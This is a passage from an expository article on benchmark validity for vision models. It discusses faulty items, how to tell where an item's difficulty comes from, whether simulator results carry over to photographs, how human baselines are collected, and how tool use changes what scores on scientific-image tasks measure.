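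Faulty pictures make up too small a share, at 16%, to explain the whole drop unless most of them are at the third depth, and the study doesn't report its human check separately by depth. On the categories that ImageNet-D covers, the tested models averaged only 19.7% on ImageNet-D's human-checked pictures and 11.8% on the Goldilocks pictures at depth three. Selected pictures can therefore be very hard without being faulty. But until people have checked the Goldilocks pictures at each depth, the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

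### Difficulty from the wrong source

Even with a correct picture and label, an item may be hard for a reason unrelated to what it is meant to test. A question about a bar chart may be hard because the model misreads the bars or because it can't do the subtraction. The designer can find out by removing the supposed difficulty, in this case by writing the bars' values into the question. The item should become easy if reading the bars was the hard part, and stay hard if the arithmetic was. CAPTURe's hints, which gave models the coordinates of the objects they had to count, follow the same logic.

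Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, made such a test part of the design process for image generators. Their benchmark has 801 prompts with strict conditions, such as 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. An AI agent proposed the tasks, and its instructions told it to test each candidate in three ways:

- Give the model the number that the prompt withholds. If the task becomes easy, it tests arithmetic.
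- Cut the number of objects to five. If the task becomes easy, it tests counting.
- Make an unusual rule normal again. If the task is still hard, the difficulty lies elsewhere.

One of their prompts illustrates the third test. It describes a novelty compass whose red needle points south, lying under the noon sun in the northern hemisphere, and models tend to draw an ordinary compass. If a model also drew the needle wrongly on an ordinary compass, the task would be testing whether it can draw a needle pointing the right way rather than whether it can follow a strange rule.

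Hu and colleagues give no results for these tests, but another of their experiments does much the same thing. They had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the prompts before the image generator GPT-Image-2.5 drew them. The language model could then do the reasoning and leave only the drawing. The table shows the share of tasks on which the picture met every condition:

| | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
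|---|---|---|
| Tasks that need a calculation | 6.5% | 55.8% |
| Accurate text in the picture | 30.4% | 62.2% |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 18.4% | 12.5% |
| All tasks | 14.9% | 33.0% |

The calculation tasks were evidently hard mostly because of the calculation, since the same generator could draw the result once it had a better prompt. The spatial tasks did not get easier, so their difficulty is probably in the drawing itself, or in something that is hard to put into words. The agent had instructions to avoid tasks that a language model could simplify by rewriting the prompt, but it produced many of them anyway. This is a good reason to run the removal test on real models instead of only predicting the result.

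A low score can also come from grading errors. Hu and colleagues use a vision-language model as the judge, and it can misjudge the details that make the tasks hard. On 117 hard questions, its direct answers matched people's 68.4% of the time. Agreement rose to 91.5% when the judge first had to mark the evidence on the picture, for example by drawing a box around each die, and a program did the counting. If the judge can't locate the evidence after several attempts, Hu and colleagues leave the task out of the image generator's score instead of counting it as a zero. This is fairer than a false zero, but it may inflate the scores of weak generators, whose pictures are more often impossible to mark.

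### From simulated rooms to photographs

A low score on synthetic images may be caused by the rendering rather than the condition under test. The most direct check is to repeat part of the experiment with real photographs.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *BEHAVIOR Vision Suite*, built a simulator that renders furnished rooms from thousands of 3D models. For each of five properties, they made 211 to 441 short videos, each following one object while only that property changed. The properties were how far a door or drawer is open, how bright the lights are, how much of the object is visible, and the camera's zoom and tilt. They tested three models that find objects from a text description. Accuracy fell steeply when less than half of the object was visible, and rose with brightness up to about the middle of the scale. Open microwaves and cabinets were harder to find than closed ones, perhaps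 because training photographs mostly show them closed.

Ge and colleagues checked these trends with 430 photographs of real objects at five matching levels, such as a microwave closed, a quarter open, half open, three quarters open and fully open. They report that the curves from the photographs resemble those from the simulator.

That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Each axis has only 15 to 22 photographed objects, so a few unusual microwaves could change the shape of a curve. The researchers don't measure how closely the two sets of curves match. Their cameras' zoom covered only the closest 30% of the simulated range, so the photographs can't confirm the finding that detection suffers when the camera is zoomed too far out.

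A separate comparison suggests which results carry over. The researchers tested the same three programs on general videos of the simulated rooms and compared the scores with published ones on COCO, a standard collection of photographs:

| Average precision | Simulated rooms | COCO photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 44.7 | 63.0 |
| RAM | 41.3 | 61.4 |
| GLIP | 41.4 | 60.8 |

The same program scores highest in both columns and the other two are nearly tied, but scores are about 20 points lower in the simulator. The two collections show different scenes, so rendering doesn't explain the whole gap. Even so, a simulator seems a better guide to which program is stronger, or which conditions lower scores, than to how often a program will fail in a real kitchen.

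### How people saw the images

Human scores on a single benchmark can range from 61% to 99% depending on how people view the images, so a model's score of 75% could be low or high by comparison.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. About half gave no human score, and another 28% gave one without the number of participants. Only one paper mentioned a time limit, and only one mentioned the screen resolution.

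The researchers then took 960 questions from ten benchmarks, reduced each to two options, and had 153 people answer them, some of them in a separate study with the original options. A picture either appeared for 80 milliseconds, too short for an eye movement, or stayed up until the person moved on. The question came either before the picture or only after it. The table shows the results from the online participants:

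| Condition | All 960 questions, two options | 192 questions, two options | Same 192 questions, original options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 ms, question after | 66.9% | 59.2% | 41.1% |
| 80 ms, question before | 68.7% | 62.3% | 41.5% |
| Unlimited time, question after | 75.8% | 67.2% | 51.0% |
| Unlimited time, question before | 81.0% | 73.6% | 57.8% |

The same people's scores differed by 14 points between the hardest and easiest conditions, and by 24 points on RealWorldQA, one of the ten benchmarks. Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat people who saw a picture briefly and read the question afterwards, but only six beat people who read the question first and took their time. Saying that "13 models outperform humans" would therefore be accurate but misleading. The models did need the pictures, because without them every model's score fell to between 49% and 60%, and guessing gives 50%.

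The answer format matters as much as the viewing time. Restoring the original two to five options lowered people's scores by 16 to 21 points and the models' scores by 18 to 26. Comparing people who chose from two options with a model that chose from five would therefore make the model look much worse than it is.

Human scores on V*, a benchmark about small details in very large photographs, vary widely. The published human accuracy is 98.95%, but in Kang and colleagues' study people scored 60.6% in the easiest condition and did no better than guessing in the hardest. The two figures come from different sets of items and answer formats, but the display probably explains more of the gap. The pictures were at most 6.7 inches wide and people couldn't zoom in, so some of the details may have been too small to see at that size. The eleven strongest models in the study could see the pictures in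 more detail. Of the questions that these models got right and most people got wrong, 76% came from V* and two other benchmarks that use large or detailed photographs, though together the three supply only 30% of the questions.

Kang and colleagues recommend letting people read the question first and look for as long as they like, because this is closest to what a vision-language model gets. For images with fine detail, people should also be able to zoom in, or the report should describe the human score as limited by the display. Short exposures still suit tests of what people recognise at a glance, but they underestimate what people can see. Each question received only four to nine responses per condition, so the study's average scores are much more reliable than its scores for any single question.

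### When the model can measure the image

Tools make it less clear what a score measures, because a model that measures the image with code may get an answer it couldn't have got by looking.

Artificial Analysis' VIALS-AA has 161 questions about scientific images, such as microscope pictures and plasmid maps, and lets models run code and inspect enlarged images. One task shows a gel, a slab through which an electric current has pulled proteins so that the lighter ones travel further. A ladder of proteins with known weights runs down one side, and the model must give the weight range of a faint spot marked "22". The right answer is 40 to 50 kilodaltons (kDa).

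Three models took very different routes. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the picture four times, looked at it and answered correctly in six turns, without measuring anything. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the ladder and the area around the spot, then calculated the weight. On a gel, the logarithm of the weight falls roughly in a straight line with distance, so between two ladder bands with weights M₁ and M₂ at heights y₁ and y₂, a spot at height y has

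ln M = ln M₁ + (ln M₂ − ln M₁) × (y − y₁) / (y₂ − y₁).

This gave 48.7 kDa for the spot and the right answer after 18 turns. It gave 53.0 kDa for the printed number "22", which sits slightly higher on the gel. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and viewed 20 images, with grids, thresholds and guide lines, and answered 50 to 70 kDa. It had apparently read the weight at the label and its arrow instead of at the spot. By Sonnet's figures, the spot is only about four pixels below the 50 kDa line, so a small error in where to look was enough to change the answer.

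Grok's error was visual. It could resolve the image, but it carefully measured the wrong place. Other failures on such a benchmark may come from faulty code, or from not knowing that weight follows a logarithmic scale. Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, who created the original VIALS questions, attribute models' errors to gaps in specialist knowledge as well as in visual reasoning. Right answers are just as ambiguous, since Astra got its answer by looking and Sonnet got its largely from arithmetic on pixel values. The score measures how well a whole system of model, tools and instructions gets information out of an image file. That is useful to a laboratory that wants to read gels, but it is a poor way to compare the models' vision.

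The scoring rule lowers the numbers further, because Artificial Analysis runs every task three times and counts it only if all three answers are right. The top score is 64%, by Gemini 4 Carbon. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once, but Kimi scored 45% and Astra 63%. Kimi's lower score therefore comes mostly from inconsistent answers across runs, not from being unable to see what the tasks required.

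Running a benchmark with and without tools helps separate these abilities, and the removal test can narrow down the cause of a single error. In the gel task, a tester could tell Grok which pixel marks the centre of the spot. If Grok then gave the right range, its only mistake was in finding the spot. If it still answered 50 to 70 kDa, it had also misread the scale.
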